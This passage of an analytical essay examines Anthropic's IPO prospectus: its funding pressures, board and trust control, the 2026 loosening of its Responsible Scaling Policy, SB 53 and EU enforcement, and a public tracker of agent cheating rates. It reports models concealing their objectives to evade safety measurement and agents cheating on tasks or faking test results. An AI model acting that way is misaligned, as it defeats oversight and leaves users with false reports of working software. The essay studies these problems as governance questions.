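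Google, one of Anthropic's largest investors, can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A delayed model could therefore cost Anthropic funding as well as sales.

Anthropic describes a culture in which AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this would mean that k is negative, so rewarding output also produces more safety work. That is plausible for some of what Anthropic does, since businesses want an agent that follows instructions, but less plausible for a decision to hold back a finished model while a rival releases one.

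The prospectus does include a case in which Anthropic lost business by keeping to a principle. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases, stay away or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

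The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up revenue for something they believe in. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to an alarming safety metric, because they were enforcing a restriction on how customers may use Claude and no test result had turned bad.

Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they pursue what their developers intend) "may decline as a result". This is an unusual case of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because the models being measured can themselves manipulate the measurement. The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research.

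Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic had still played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The prospectus does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the complaint about sacrifices seems stronger than the one about danger. Investors who have been told plainly that safety may delay products have less reason to feel misled when it does.

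### Who controls the company

Control of Anthropic involves four groups: the directors, an independent trust, the founders and the employees.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement lets them give up profit for safety without breaching their duty to shareholders, but it doesn't specify how much. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so someone harmed by a Claude model can't sue under it.

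The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, but one seat was empty at the time of the filing. The trustees choose their own successors.

The founders choose the other three directors. They jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters however many ordinary shares the company issues. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the group for 90 days. After that the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

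Employees can overrule the trust on one seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated seat among the trust's four. If it refuses, employees vote on the choice. The same applies if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on the nominating committee.

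The trustees can fill three of the board's seven seats on their own authority, one short of a majority. If they want a board that will delay a dangerous model, they may have to win over the employees to fill a fourth seat, and many employees own shares that a delay could make less valuable. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees revolted and helped bring him back. Anthropic's employees might side with the trustees, since many joined because of the company's mission, but the trustees can't count on it.

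The trust didn't have a working majority when Anthropic filed. One of its four board seats had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the company's certificate of incorporation at the start of October. Dario Amodei, another founder, held that post. The trustees could have changed the balance by filling the empty seat.

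It is less clear who could abolish the trust. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found no such power in the October certificate and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public. A few days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

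Anthropic warned that ordinary shareholders generally can't affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". They can still sell their shares, which was apparently enough to influence American mine owners after the disclosure law, but those investors had injury figures to react to.

### Arguments about the design

Anthropic's case for the trust starts from a weakness in public benefit corporations. Their directors may consider the public interest, but only shareholders can hold them to account for it. Anthropic wanted directors with both the accountability and the incentives to balance profit against the public interest when a decision could affect people far beyond the company. It justifies the founders' 50.1% by describing them as "distinctly equipped" to look after the mission.

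The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter's sale to Elon Musk to explain the structure's purpose. Twitter's directors might have distrusted Musk, but he offered so much money that their duty to shareholders all but required them to sell. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)). Anthropic's founders can similarly accept a bad quarter without fearing that investors will vote them out.

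Critics point out that the design relies on the people in it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character and noted that the founders had helped to select the first ones. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The backgrounds of the four trustees at the time of the filing support his view. They were a global health executive, a former head of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank, and a physicist.

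The trustees also can't stop a release themselves. They have no authority over daily management or strategy and act mainly by giving advice and choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Nor had Frazier seen an explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). By contrast, an agreement with California's attorney general explicitly gives OpenAI's safety committee the power to halt a release.

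The design therefore does much more to protect Anthropic's leaders from investors than to stop those leaders from overriding a safety finding. It is valuable if the main danger is a shareholder revolt over a delayed product, but helps less if the founders themselves conclude that stopping would be a mistake, as happened with the company's best-known commitment.

### The promise to stop

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As a model became capable of more serious harm, it moved up a level and needed stronger safeguards against theft and misuse. If Anthropic couldn't provide them in time, it would pause scaling or delay deployment until it could. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these commitments substantially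 only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe.

This was a gate, and it had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it released the model with level 3 safeguards as a precaution. But shortly before the release, it narrowed the security requirements for that level so that they no longer covered some threats from insiders. The change may have been sensible, but the company adjusted the gate while a product release depended on it, as OpenAI later did with its Critical safeguards.

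The February 2026 revision removed the automatic stop. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of the strictest safeguards are in the second group. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. *TIME* reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

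The first of those conditions could make the second irrelevant. In a close race, each developer can honestly believe that a rival is ahead. If all of them followed Anthropic's rule, they might all see a serious risk and still not slow down.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a founder, told *TIME* that stopping the company's model training while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped for, and a company might be unable to achieve the strongest security measures without government help. The tests were also less conclusive than it had expected. Quick tests could show that a model had biological knowledge, but not whether it would help a novice in a real laboratory, and newer models had arrived by the time a longer study was finished.

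Anthropic also cited the rule's effect on its own judgment as a reason for the change. It said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, argued more generally that a firm commitment to stop pressures staff to conclude that a model hasn't crossed the line, or that the existing safeguards are good enough.

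That is a serious argument, and it fits the case of English ambulance services, which "corrected" their response times after the target began to carry sanctions. But removing the consequence gives up a lot to get people to measure more honestly. The pressure arises because the people who judge whether a model has crossed the threshold work for the company that would have to stop. Boeing has the same motive to see its factory indicators favourably, so the FAA kept the final decision for itself. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to stop and asked an outside body to judge the threshold. That wouldn't have solved the problem of rivals carrying on, which seems to have been the more important reason for the change.

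Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, saw the revision as a sign that methods for assessing and controlling risk were falling behind the models. Painter welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Another objection is that Anthropic dropped the commitment partly because stopping would hurt the company, even though the commitment was meant to let people predict what Anthropic would do in that situation.

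Under the policy, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, so the trust had a say in the revision but no separate veto.

Anthropic can still hold a model back when no rule requires it. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, to selected organizations, and said its scaling policy hadn't required this. A capability finding can therefore change what Anthropic sells, but outsiders can't predict when that will happen again, and a future chief executive could decide differently without breaking any promise.

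Anthropic now seems to regard stopping as something developers must do together. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Kaplan's December reply to OpenAI's perplexity proposal was similar, offering to collaborate but warning that developers could easily game the measure. Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to watch for dangers that include this kind of automated AI research.

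### What outsiders can enforce

Until recently, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked only its reputation. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have changed that to different degrees. The two state laws apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | Must the developer follow its own framework? | May it rewrite the framework? | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
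|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if it publishes a material change and the reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | Yes, on similar terms | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it has signed the code | Yes, but it must tell the EU's AI Office what changed and why | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act | Voluntary code; power to fine began in August 2026 |

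SB 53 makes developers answerable to the state for following their published safety frameworks. To skip a safeguard, a developer must first change its framework and publicly explain the change, which is roughly what Anthropic did in February. This requirement makes overrides visible, as Google's "silver bullet" rule does, but it doesn't prevent them.

The law may also encourage vague promises. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to stop training if a model scores above 60% on a certain test than a promise to "consider appropriate measures", so a careful lawyer would prefer the vaguer one. Anthropic has reduced its legal exposure in another way, by publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describing the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Weakening the policy therefore doesn't necessarily change what California can enforce.

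The state penalties are tiny for Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A state could allege several violations, and a public finding that a developer had ignored its own safety rules might cost it more in lost customers than the fine. But a company that weighed only the fine against the revenue from a launch would pay the fine, much as Meta's staff expected any settlement over scam ads to cost less than the ads brought in.

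The European maximum is much larger. Four quarters like Anthropic's third would produce $68 billion of revenue, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. The code also demands more of developers' decisions than the state laws do. A developer that signs it, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under the criteria in its framework. The developer still writes those criteria and makes the first judgment. Meta refused to sign, but it is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

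Only public authorities can impose these penalties, and whether they do will depend on how well a state attorney general or the AI Office can evaluate a model. The FAA's record at Boeing suggests that the power to inspect is not enough.

### Comparing how often agents cheat

Outsiders can also run their own tests. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

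These figures are public and show clear differences between models, whereas one of the nuclear industry's ratings is secret and the other puts almost every reactor in the top category. Customers should also care about what they measure, because an agent that fakes a test result leaves its user with broken software and a false report that it works. If the rates carried over to ordinary work, a company that ran 1,000 tasks a day would get 8 dishonest results from Astra, 41 from Fable and 628 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. They probably won't carry over exactly, because a scenario designed to tempt an agent into cheating isn't typical of a day's work.

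Small differences in the ranking may mean little. If every scenario counts equally, each makes up 4% of the total, so Fable's 4.1% could come from occasional cheating in every scenario or almost entirely from one scenario in which the model always cheats. In the second case, the result would mainly concern customers whose work resembles that scenario. The gap between the two Google models is too large to explain this way, so a buyer can't rely on the developer's name.

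Buyers should also ask who runs the tests. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and OpenAI's model ranked first. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests. Developers will also train their models to do well on a public ranking. That could make agents more honest or teach them to recognise a test. The second possibility is especially worrying because Anthropic says its models are getting better at concealing what they do.

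A buyer could make such a metric matter more by writing it into a contract. Mustin's interviews suggested that reliability targets mattered more when a company had promised them to customers. A bank could demand a refund if independent checks found cheating in more than 1% of an agent's tasks, so the developer would lose revenue when the safety metric got worse. This would work best for harm that the buyer suffers and can detect. A bank has much less reason to pay extra to keep a model from helping a stranger make a weapon.
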